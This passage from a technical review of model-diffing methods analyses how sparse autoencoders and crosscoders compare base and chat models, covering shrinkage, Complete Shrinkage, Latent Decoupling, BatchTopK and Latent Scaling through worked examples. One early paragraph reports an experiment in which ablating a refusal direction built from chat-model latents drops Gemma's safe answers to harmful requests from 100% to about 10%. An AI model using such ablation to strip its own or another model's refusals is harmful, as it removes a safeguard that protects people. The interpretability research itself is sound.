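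*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well base SAEs transfer to chat models, using six pairs of models. Moving a base SAE from general text to chat text increased the share of variance left unexplained by about 5 percentage points, and moving it from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3. On tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9), only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Since reconstruction was still good, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts appear and seldom creates new ones.

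This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because their SAEs kept the 100 strongest latents on each token. An overlap of 50% means that about 33 of the 100 latents changed. Many of these could have been weak latents near the cut-off, and replacing them would hardly affect the reconstruction. So reconstruction can be good and overlap low even when most concepts change only slightly.

Their refusal experiment is more convincing. They selected the 64 latents whose activations in Gemma 2 2B's chat model rose most from harmless to harmful requests, and combined their decoder vectors to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the chat model reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built the same way from the base model's activations reduced it only to about 70%, and the two sets shared only five latents. But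 they read the chat model's activations at the end of the chat template and the base model's at a line break after a plain instruction, so some of the difference may come from the format.

### What a change in a fixed SAE's output means

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, because the SAE's weights stay fixed, "any change in latent outputs after fine-tuning reflects a genuine representational shift". Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, already a chat model, on four separate tasks and compared its activations before and after. At layer 22, after fine-tuning on a logical inference task, the model activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, compared with 0.557 for the latent activations.

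A fixed SAE always produces the same output for the same input, so a different output means that the model's activation changed, but not necessarily that the concept named by the latent did. A larger activation norm or interference can also change the output. A small change in the latents' inputs can also cause a large change in their outputs. For example, if two JumpReLU latents have thresholds of 1.0 and their inputs change from (1.08, 0.90) to (0.90, 1.08), the cosine similarity between the old and new inputs is 0.98. The outputs change from (1.08, 0) to (0, 1.08), which have a cosine similarity of zero.

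Even at a raw similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them, so fine-tuning could have made real changes to the activations. Chopra is right that a high raw similarity can hide such changes. But the fall to 0.557 combines them with the effect of the thresholds, and the comparison does not separate the two.

Chopra also moved the original activations one standard deviation along each main direction of change and counted the latents that switched on or off. In every task, latents for apparently unrelated subjects switched, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning may change more than its target. But this count gives a move from 0.99 to 1.01 the same weight as a move from 0 to 10. Random shifts of the same size would show how many switches to expect from latents that lie near their thresholds by chance.

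The model may have changed even if a latent's output has not. For example, a projection can rise from 0.2 to 0.9 without the latent firing. A change along a direction missing from the dictionary may also have no clear effect on any latent.

### Partial remedies

Differences in activation length are the easiest to correct. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked fine-tuning by projecting model activations onto seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Typical activation length varied about 80-fold across their models, so they divided each model's changes in projection by the length of its average activation before fine-tuning. This makes different models comparable, but it does not correct for activations growing during fine-tuning, because the divisor stays the same throughout a run.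 For example, if fine-tuning increases activation length from 100 to 120 and a projection from 0.90 to 1.08, dividing both projections by 100 preserves the increase, while dividing each by the activation length in its own model gives 0.009 both times.

Rescaling activations by their average length assumes that fine-tuning lengthens them uniformly. If fine-tuning instead lengthens them by strengthening one dominant concept, rescaling makes every other concept look weaker. A few tokens with extremely long activations can also distort the average.

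Researchers can avoid the threshold problem by reading a latent's value before the activation function. Bolik and colleagues did this when they studied why some latents that fire on "shovel" stop firing when an adjective such as "yellow" comes before it. They distinguished latents whose values had fallen to around zero from those with strongly negative values, which they interpret as suppression. Reading the latent this way in two models would give values of 0.90 and 1.08, whereas the latent activations show absence in one model and presence in the other. But it would not show how much of the 0.90 came from interference, which matters more at low values because the concept itself contributes little there.

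A third remedy replaces the average activation with a measure that doesn't depend on the latent's arbitrary scale. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, matched latents between SAEs trained from different random starting points on the same model. They weighted each latent by its *energy*, the average squared length of its contribution to the reconstruction:

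$$w_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\|f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j\|_2^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Multiplying the latent activation by $c$ and dividing the decoder vector by $c$ leaves the energy unchanged. Energy also gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose the decoder vectors have length 1, and one latent fires with strength 10 on 1% of tokens while another fires with strength 1 on 10% of tokens. Their average activations are equal, but the first has an energy of 1 and the second has an energy of 0.1. Frequency still matters, since a latent that fires with strength 1 on every token also has an energy of 1.

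Suvorikova and colleagues did not compare base and fine-tuned models. With one SAE on two models, energies would still depend on which tokens crossed the threshold. In a crosscoder, dividing one energy by the other cancels the shared latent activation. If $\ell_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\ell_j^{\text{chat}}$ are again the lengths of the two decoder vectors, the ratio is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,(\ell_j^{\text{base}})^2}{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,(\ell_j^{\text{chat}})^2}=\left(\frac{\ell_j^{\text{base}}}{\ell_j^{\text{chat}}}\right)^2$$

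The energy ratio depends only on the decoder norms, which it squares. For latent 70149, the base decoder vector is about 13% as long as the chat decoder vector, so the ratio is below 2%. If training made the base vector too short, squaring exaggerates the error. Latent Scaling fits the latent directly to each model's activations, so it does not rely on the base decoder vector.

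## How a sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive

An L1 penalty raises the training loss in proportion to the length of the vector each latent adds to the reconstruction, so training can lower the loss by making these vectors slightly too short. This makes concepts look weaker than they are in an ordinary SAE, and in a crosscoder it can shrink a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the base model contains the concept.

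### Shrinkage in an ordinary sparse autoencoder

Take an SAE with a single latent that points exactly along one concept's direction. The concept has strength $g$ on some tokens and is absent from the rest. When the latent fires, it adds a vector of length $a$ to the reconstruction, where $a$ is the latent activation times the length of the decoder vector. If the penalty is $c$ per unit of length, the loss on a token that contains the concept is

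$$(a-g)^2+c\,a$$

The derivative, $2(a-g)+c$, is zero at $a=g-c/2$. A latent activation can't be negative, so the best contribution is

$$a^*=\max\left(0,\;g-\tfrac{c}{2}\right)$$

For a concept of strength 1, this gives $1-c/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the case $c=1$, where the SAE reconstructs 1/2 although a perfect reconstruction is possible. This underestimate is called *shrinkage*. It doesn't depend on how often the concept occurs, because frequency multiplies both parts of the loss equally.

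The penalty subtracts the same amount, $c/2$, from the strength of every concept, so weak concepts lose a larger share. With $c=0.6$, a strength of 10 becomes 9.7, a strength of 1 becomes 0.7, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0.1. Any strength at or below 0.3 becomes 0. For a concept of strength $g$, a very small contribution $a$ reduces the squared error by about $2ga$ but adds a penalty of $ca$, so it lowers the total loss only if $g$ is greater than $c/2$. A penalty of $ca^2$ would be negligible near zero, and the best contribution would be $g/(1+c)$, which is smaller than $g$ but never zero.

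The same effect occurs in Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") regression, which fits a linear model while penalising the absolute size of each coefficient. The penalty shrinks all the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero, which selects the ones that remain. An SAE needs this selection because otherwise hundreds of latents would fire on every token, but the penalty also shrinks the activations of the latents that do fire.

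Trained SAEs show the effect too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a test that keeps an SAE's decoder fixed and searches for the latent activations that give the best reconstruction. The search tended to increase the activations in ReLU SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which don't.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoder both detects which latents should fire and estimates how strongly. The sparsity penalty is necessary for detection but biases the estimate. Their Gated SAE separates the two tasks and applies the penalty only to detection. They found that rescaling the latents of an ordinary SAE after training only partly repairs the damage, because the penalty can also lead training to worse encoder and decoder directions.

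### Complete Shrinkage

A crosscoder has two contributions to shrink. Let a concept have strength $s^{\text{base}}$ in the base model and $s^{\text{chat}}$ in the chat model on the tokens where its latent fires, and let $a^{\text{base}}$ and $a^{\text{chat}}$ be the lengths of the latent's two contributions. If the latent points in the right direction in both models and no other latent reconstructs the concept, the L1 crosscoder's loss on such a token is

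$$(a^{\text{base}}-s^{\text{base}})^2+(a^{\text{chat}}-s^{\text{chat}})^2+\mu\,(a^{\text{base}}+a^{\text{chat}})$$

No term contains both contributions, so training can minimise over each separately, and the SAE result applies twice. With strengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model and a penalty of $\mu=0.6$, the fitted contributions are

$$a^{\text{chat}}=1-0.3=0.7,\qquad a^{\text{base}}=\max(0,\;0.25-0.3)=0$$

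The latent's Δnorm is therefore 1, the score of a concept that the base model lacks completely. Without the penalty, the base decoder vector would be a quarter as long as the chat vector and Δnorm would be 0.875, below the cut-off of 0.9 for a chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues call this error *Complete Shrinkage*. The base model's 0.25 remains in the reconstruction error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$, where a researcher can look for it.

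The next table keeps the chat strength at 1 and the penalty at 0.6.

| Base strength | Fitted base contribution | Δnorm without the penalty | Δnorm with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the penalty, a latent counts as chat-only if the concept's base strength is at most 44% of its chat strength, compared with 20% without it, so the label can be wrong even when the base vector is nonzero. The error also depends on absolute strength. If both strengths in the first example were ten times as large, the contributions would be 9.7 and 2.2 and Δnorm would be 0.89, close to the correct value. Concepts that are weak in both models, and weaker in the base model, are therefore most at risk of being mislabeled.

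Real concepts vary in strength from token to token, and the remainders $\mathbf{r}(x)$ left over by the other latents don't all point the same way. The penalty can be added to the earlier formula for the base decoder vector, still holding the latent activations and the other latents fixed:

$$\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mu\sum_i f_j(x_i)}{2\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_2}\right)\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2},\qquad \mathbf{v}=\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{r}(x_i)$$

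The fraction on the right is the old formula, and the factor in front of it lies between 0 and 1. The factor is 0 when $\|\mathbf{v}\|_2/\sum_i f_j(x_i)$ is at most $\mu/2$. This ratio is the length of the average remainder, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on each token. A base decoder vector of zero therefore means only that the average remainder was too short to justify the penalty, and the base model may still have the concept.

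Rescaling after training can't repair this error, because zero times any number is still zero.

### Summing two norms or taking one

Instead of summing the two decoder lengths, the L1 crosscoder could place the vectors end to end and penalise the length of the combined, or *stacked*, vector:

$$\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2^2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2}$$

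The second version treats the crosscoder as an ordinary SAE trained on both models' activations joined into one vector. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum because it helps uncover latents specific to one layer or model and makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They acknowledge that the second version might seem the natural choice, and they report that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents.

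The two penalties behave differently when the base vector is short. Under the sum, lengthening the base contribution by a small amount raises the penalty by $\mu$ times that amount, however short the contribution is. Under the stacked norm, that increase is multiplied by $a^{\text{base}}/\sqrt{(a^{\text{base}})^2+(a^{\text{chat}})^2}$. If the chat vector is not zero, this factor approaches zero as the base contribution does, so slightly lengthening a very short base vector adds almost nothing to the penalty.

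The same distinction arises in regression with grouped coefficients. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, discuss a penalty that sums the length of each group's coefficient vector. It makes the coefficients in a group either all zero or all nonzero. *sparsegl* (2022), which presents software for such regressions, attributes the removal of groups to a vector's length having no derivative at zero. For fixed latent activations, training a crosscoder's decoder is a regression of this kind. The summed penalty treats each latent's base vector and chat vector as two separate groups, so it can set one to zero and keep the other. The stacked penalty treats them as a single group, so it can only remove both or keep both.

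In the example with strengths of 0.25 and 1, the stacked strength is $\sqrt{0.25^2+1^2}\approx1.03$. A penalty of 0.6 shortens the stacked vector by 0.3, which multiplies both models' contributions by about 0.71, reducing them to 0.18 and 0.71. Because both shrink by the same factor, Δnorm stays at 0.875.

However, the stacked norm favors merging unrelated concepts into shared latents, which can hide real differences between the models. Suppose one concept is found only in the base model and an unrelated one only in the chat model, and both always appear on the same tokens with strength 1. The stacked penalty is $1+1=2$ if they are stored as two latents, but only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ if they are merged into one. With the sum, the penalty is 2 either way. This may help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw no exclusive latents when they used a joint norm, although the formula alone would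 still give a zero base vector to a concept that the base model lacks.

### Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage leaves part of the base activation unexplained. The L1 loss also permits an error in which the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose both models contain a concept and latent $j$ represents it with activation $\alpha$ and decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$. The crosscoder could replace it with two latents, $p$ and $q$, that also fire with activation $\alpha$ on the same tokens:

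$$\mathbf{d}_p^{\text{base}}=\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}},\quad \mathbf{d}_p^{\text{chat}}=\mathbf{0},\qquad\qquad \mathbf{d}_q^{\text{base}}=\mathbf{0},\quad \mathbf{d}_q^{\text{chat}}=\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Latent $p$ rebuilds the concept in the base model and latent $q$ rebuilds it in the chat model, so both reconstructions are the same as before. The penalty is the same too:

$$\alpha\big(\|\mathbf{d}_p^{\text{base}}\|_2+0\big)+\alpha\big(0+\|\mathbf{d}_q^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)=\alpha\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

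The L1 loss is the same for both arrangements, but Δnorm gives $q$ a score of 1 and $p$ a score of 0, as if fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues call this error *Latent Decoupling*, and it again results from summing the norms. Lindsey and colleagues explain that, for crosscoders that span several layers, their penalty approximates the number of latent-layer pairs. With two models, it approximates the number of latent-model pairs, which is two in both arrangements. If each vector contributes a length of 1, a stacked norm would give the single latent a lower penalty, 1.41 instead of 2 for the two separate latents.

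If the concept fires on exactly the same text in both models, then leaving aside the loss on a single token, the twins' only disadvantage is that they take up two places in a limited dictionary. This disadvantage disappears when the concept fires on partly different text in each model. Suppose the concept is present with strength 1 on 100 tokens: in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. An interpretable dictionary would use three latents, one for each case, but an L1 crosscoder can cover all three cases with two.

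| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent | Fires on 60 tokens | None |
| Chat-only latent | Fires on 30 tokens | Fires on 90 tokens |
| Base-only latent | Fires on 10 tokens | Fires on 70 tokens |
| Total L1 penalty, in units of $\mu$ | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 90 + 70 = 160 |
| Total number of firings | 100 | 160 |

The loss is equal again, but now the misleading arrangement uses one fewer dictionary latent. Its encoder may also be easier to learn, because the chat-only latent can detect the concept from the chat model alone, whereas a shared latent has to fire only when the concept is present in both models.

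Calling the resulting latent chat-only is correct for 30 of its 90 tokens. On those tokens, the concept is present only in the chat model, so fine-tuning did change where the concept appears. On the other 60, the base model contains it just as strongly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had this kind of situation in mind when they suggested that one concept of refusal might appear as two exclusive latents.

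Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma. In each pair, the chat-only latent's chat vector and the base-only latent's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. One-to-one pairs cannot explain all the chat-only latents, because each one would need its own base-only partner, and the crosscoder has fewer than half as many base-only latents as chat-only ones.

Latent Decoupling can also occur without a single twin, when several other latents jointly rebuild the concept in the base model. The losses are then no longer exactly equal, because the lengths of several vectors add up to at least the length of their sum. For example, two perpendicular vectors, each of length 0.71, add up to a vector of length 1, but their penalty is 1.41. An L1 crosscoder would have to lower the loss elsewhere to offset the larger penalty, for example by reusing latents that are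 needed anyway.

### Why BatchTopK should reduce both errors

BatchTopK has no norm penalty, so once a latent is among the strongest in the batch, its base vector can be as long as the reconstruction requires. In the Complete Shrinkage example, the fitted contributions are 0.25 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and Δnorm is 0.875. A concept's strength in the chat model helps preserve its weak contribution in the base model, because selecting the latent once keeps both contributions.

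BatchTopK discourages twins more than L1 does. A single shared latent takes one place on each token and a pair of twins takes two, which leaves fewer for other concepts. In the example with 100 tokens, the three-latent solution uses 100 places and the two-latent solution uses 160. Minder and colleagues therefore expect a BatchTopK crosscoder to tend to learn the three-latent solution, although they note that it needs more room in the dictionary.

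The strength of that preference depends on the overlap. If both models contained the concept on only 2 of the 100 tokens, merging would use 102 places instead of 100, and saving a dictionary entry might well justify the two extra places. The chat-only label would then be nearly right. BatchTopK most strongly discourages the worst errors, where the concept fires on almost the same text in both models.

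Kassem and colleagues cite these two errors as their reason for choosing BatchTopK in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Their citation shows that the argument has been influential, but it is not a separate test of whether the argument is correct.

### The bias towards shared latents

The rule that discourages twin latents also puts concepts found in only one model at a disadvantage. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If only one can be active, the rule selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent would help the chat model more than the shared one helps either model. An L1 crosscoder does not fix the number of active latents, so both could fire.

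The bias may be even stronger than this example suggests, because BatchTopK ranks latents by the total length of their contributions rather than by how much they reduce the loss. If the shared latent contributes a correct vector of length 0.6 to each model, and the exclusive latent contributes a correct vector of length 1.0 to one model, the shared latent still ranks higher, at 1.2. But it reduces the squared error by only $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$, compared with 1.0 for the exclusive latent.

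Minder and colleagues tried two other ranking rules. The first uses the stacked norm, which in this example gives the shared latent a score of $\sqrt{0.72}\approx0.85$ and ranks the exclusive latent first. It yielded no more chat-specific latents (chat-only latents that also pass the Latent Scaling test) than the standard rule.

The second rule gives each model its own budget of $k$ latents per token and ranks latents by $f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{m}\|_2$ for model $m$ alone, so an exclusive latent is no longer ranked against the combined value of a shared one. As the researchers expected, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents. But the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

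This may be because a shared latent now takes one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's, just as a pair of twins does. Separate budgets therefore favor neither option, the same condition that made decoupling possible under L1. They could also bring back something like Complete Shrinkage, since a weak base contribution must now be large enough by itself to get a place. Minder and colleagues conclude that the standard rule's preference for shared latents helps keep out false chat-only latents.

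*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* takes the opposite view, arguing that a safety auditor loses more by missing a real difference than by checking a false one. Its *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's decoder vectors at zero for those latents. The reserved latents get no training signal from the other model's reconstruction error, so nothing pushes them to become shared. In tests on artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also raised the false positive rate.

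If the designers fix a latent's decoder vector for one model at zero before training, that zero is not evidence about the model. If they reserve more exclusive latents than there are real differences, shared concepts can fill the extra ones. The design may be especially prone to this when the two models are closely related. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the researchers found what they call "mirror features", which they link to the matching sets of exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described.

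### What the loss functions leave open

These calculations show that an L1 crosscoder can label a shared concept as chat-only, and that some of these errors lower its loss. The number of false chat-only latents also depends on the models themselves. In the Complete Shrinkage example, the penalty creates a false label only for concepts whose base strength is between 20% and 44% of their chat strength, and the calculations don't determine how many concepts in Gemma fall in that range.

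Latent Decoupling is even harder to predict. The loss is the same with or without twins, so the outcome may depend on the random starting values and on how crowded the dictionary is. The calculations also treat one concept at a time and assume that training finds the best solution, while a real crosscoder adjusts tens of thousands of overlapping latents at once.

BatchTopK removes the norm penalty, which is one cause of short base vectors, but it does not rule out Latent Decoupling.

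## Measuring presence by regression with Latent Scaling

Because decoder norms can be misleading, Latent Scaling measures how strongly a latent's concept is present directly from each model's activations, using regression to find the multiple of the latent that best fits them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* to detect and filter out latents affected by Complete Shrinkage or Latent Decoupling. They took the idea from Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who had rescaled the latents of ordinary SAEs.

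### Fitting one multiplier for each model

The method needs a latent's activations on a large set of tokens, its chat decoder vector, and both models' activations on the same tokens. For each model $m$, the regression finds the multiplier $\beta$ that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to the model activations:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_i\big\|\beta\,f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{h}^{m}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

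The *scaling ratio* compares the two multipliers:

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model's activations contain little of the latent's direction on the tokens where it fires. A ratio near 1 means they contain about as much of it as the chat model's activations do. Both fits use the chat decoder vector, so the ratio doesn't depend on whether training shortened or deleted the base decoder vector.

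To solve for $\beta$, write $f_i$ for the latent activation on token $i$, $\mathbf{d}$ for the chat decoder vector and $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the model activation. The sum of squares expands to

$$\beta^2\|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2\sum_i f_i^2-2\beta\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)+\sum_i\|\mathbf{h}_i\|_2^2$$

This is a parabola in $\beta$ that opens upwards, and setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

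$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2\sum_i f_i^2}$$

Tokens on which the latent doesn't fire add nothing to either sum. The latent's arbitrary scale has no effect on $\beta$. The denominator is also the same for both models and cancels in the ratio:

$$\nu=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{base}})}{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}})}$$

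The scaling ratio therefore compares how far the two models' activations extend along the same direction, and gives more weight to tokens where the latent fires strongly.

### Strength and frequency in a single number

Minder and colleagues explain $\beta$ with a simplified case in which everything is either on or off. The latent activation is 0 or 1, the decoder vector has length 1, and the activations contain the concept with strength $\alpha$ or not at all. The formula then reduces to

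$$\beta=\alpha\cdot P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{latent fires})$$

Suppose the chat model contains the concept with strength 1 whenever the latent fires, so its multiplier is 1. A base multiplier of 0.25 could mean that the base model contains the concept at a quarter of the strength on all those tokens, or at full strength on only a quarter of them. Fine-tuning would have amplified the concept everywhere in the first case and extended it to new text in the second. The scaling ratio is 0.25 either way, so researchers would have to look at individual tokens to tell the cases apart.

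When latent activations vary, strong firings can dominate the result. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 90 tokens and strength 10 on 10 tokens, and the chat model's activations match it exactly. If the base model matches it on the 90 weak tokens and lacks the concept on the 10 strong ones, the scaling ratio is

$$\nu=\frac{90\times1^2}{90\times1^2+10\times10^2}\approx0.08$$

The latent looks specific to the chat model even though the base model contains the concept on 90% of the tokens where the latent fires. This weighting is reasonable if the weak firings are mostly noise, but weak firings can also reflect a broader version of the concept.

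Latent Scaling can also be used without a crosscoder. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) also applied it to an SAE trained on the chat model alone and to one trained on the difference between the two models' activations. They note that the chat SAE will have trouble revealing an old concept that the chat model uses in a new context. For example, if one latent covers 80 tokens where both models contain the concept and 20 where only the chat model does, the on/off formula gives a ratio of 0.8, so the latent looks shared. A crosscoder can learn a separate latent for the 20 new tokens, with a ratio of 0.

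The researchers also tried an SAE trained on the base model, computing its latent activations from the chat model. The latents with low scaling ratios were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from the chat format's special tokens and an SAE that was too small or undertrained. A low ratio therefore does not guarantee that a latent represents a recognisable concept.

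### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

A high $\nu$ for a chat-only latent means the label is wrong, because the base model's activations contain the latent's direction, but it does not explain why the crosscoder left the latent without a base decoder vector. After Complete Shrinkage the concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, and after Latent Decoupling it is in the reconstruction. Fitting the whole activation combines the two, so Minder and colleagues fit the error and the reconstruction separately.

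For the *error ratio*, the regression target is what remains of each model's activation when latent $j$ is left out of the reconstruction:

$$\mathbf{y}_i^{\varepsilon,m}=\mathbf{h}^{m}(x_i)-\sum_{k\neq j}f_k(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_k^{m}-\mathbf{b}^{m},\qquad \nu_j^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}$$

Leaving the latent out of the reconstruction matters most for the chat model. If the latent reconstructed its part of the chat activations well, the ordinary chat error would contain almost nothing along its direction, and the ratio's denominator would be close to zero. With the latent left out, the chat target includes its whole contribution, and the chat multiplier is about 1.

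The appendix that specifies these targets has $+\,\mathbf{b}^{m}$ at the end instead of $-\,\mathbf{b}^{m}$, probably because a pair of brackets is missing. The constant vector is part of the reconstruction, so it has to be subtracted with the rest, and adding it would leave it in the target twice.

For the *reconstruction ratio*, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model:

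$$\mathbf{y}_i^{r,m}=\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x_i),\qquad \nu_j^{r}=\frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

A chat-only latent adds almost nothing to the base reconstruction. If its direction still appears there, other latents must have supplied it.

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They do not derive either threshold, but the first has a natural interpretation. The error target is the same remainder $\mathbf{r}(x)$ that determines the best base decoder vector without a sparsity penalty. If the concept has the same direction in both models, the error ratio is therefore the length the base vector would have without the penalty, divided by the chat vector's length. An error ratio of 0.2 then corresponds to a Δnorm of 0.9, the cut-off for a chat-only latent, so the error-ratio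 test in effect applies that cut-off again without the penalty.

### Diagnosing shrinkage and decoupling

The earlier example of Complete Shrinkage had a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and an L1 penalty that reduced the latent's contributions to 0.7 and 0. With a chat decoder vector of length 1, the latent activation is 0.7. No other latent reconstructs the concept, so the error targets contain the full strengths:

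$$\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}=\frac{0.25}{0.7}\approx0.36,\qquad \beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}=\frac{1}{0.7}\approx1.43,\qquad \nu^{\varepsilon}=0.25$$

The penalty made the latent activation too small, which inflates both multipliers by the same factor, so their ratio is still correct. The base reconstruction contains none of the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 0. This latent fails the test because its error ratio is above 0.2, and the low reconstruction ratio suggests that shrinkage is the cause.

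In an example of Latent Decoupling, perfect twins store a concept that has strength 1 in both models. For the chat-only latent, the base error target is 0 because the twin already accounts for the concept, while the chat error target is 1. This gives a misleadingly perfect error ratio of 0. Both reconstructions contain the concept with strength 1, so the reconstruction ratio is 1 and the latent fails.

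| Case | Error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ | Ratio on whole activations $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, strengths 1 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfect twins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Twins that overlap on 60 of the chat-only latent's 90 tokens | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shared concept stored as one shared latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

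The two ratios can be used to identify errors only in latents already labelled chat-only, because high values of both are correct for a shared latent (last row). Minder and colleagues compute the ratios for a sample of shared latents as a reference and check whether the chat-only latents have similar values.

A latent can fail both tests even when decoupling is the reason it has no base decoder vector. Under the same L1 penalty, perfect twins would each contribute 0.7 instead of 1. The base-only twin would leave 0.3 of the concept unexplained, so the chat-only latent would have an error ratio of 0.3 as well as a reconstruction ratio of 1. For a concept ten times as strong, the leftover would still be 0.3, but the error ratio would be only 0.03.

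### Constant offsets and overlapping concepts

Hypothetical cases show where the measure can go wrong. The regression has no intercept, so it treats everything along the decoder direction as evidence of the concept, including a constant that is present on every token. Suppose both models' activations have a constant component of 0.3 along a latent's direction, and the chat model adds a concept of strength 1 that the base model lacks. With a latent activation of 1, the result is

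$$\nu=\frac{0.3}{0.3+1}\approx0.23$$

The correct value is 0. The error ratio avoids this problem if the crosscoder's constant vectors have absorbed the offset, because the target subtracts those vectors. With the sign printed in the appendix, the error ratio would instead be $0.6/1.6\approx0.38$, and a truly new concept would fail the test. The reconstruction ratio keeps the offset because the reconstruction includes the constant vector.

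An offset in the opposite direction distorts the ratio the other way. If a concept has strength 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, an offset of −0.3 reduces the projections to 0.2 and 0.7, and the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Researchers could correct for both offsets by subtracting each model's average activation or fitting an intercept. For an on/off latent, they would have to include tokens where it doesn't fire. Otherwise the latent's activation would be constant, and the regression couldn't separate its effect from the intercept.

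Overlap between concepts causes a similar error. Latent Scaling fits each latent separately, so it also counts the contributions of other concepts on the same tokens to the latent's direction. Suppose a second concept has strength 5 in both models, always appears when the latent fires, and has a direction whose inner product with the latent's is 0.2. This second concept adds 1 to both projections. If the latent's own concept has strength 1 in the chat model and is absent from the base model, the projections are 2 and 1. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.5, which is just high enough for the latent to fail, although the base model doesn't contain its concept.

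The error ratio is again more robust, since it subtracts the second concept's contribution if another latent has reconstructed it. Minder and colleagues expect even chat-specific latents to have reconstruction ratios above zero because latents interact, which is a reason to use a looser cut-off for that ratio. But a reconstruction ratio of 0.5 could come from decoupling on half the tokens or from an unrelated concept that tends to appear alongside the latent's own. Fitting all the latents together could separate two concepts with different directions, but it could not divide a shared concept between twin latents that have the same direction and fire on the same tokens.

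### Rotated directions and shared coordinates

Latent Scaling measures how much of the chat model's direction is present in the base model. If the base model represents the same concept equally strongly along a direction 60 degrees away, its projection on the chat direction is $\cos60^\circ=0.5$, so the scaling ratio is 0.5. At 90 degrees the ratio would be 0, and the latent would look completely new. These ratios are correct for that definition of presence, but they don't show whether the base model can represent the concept at all.

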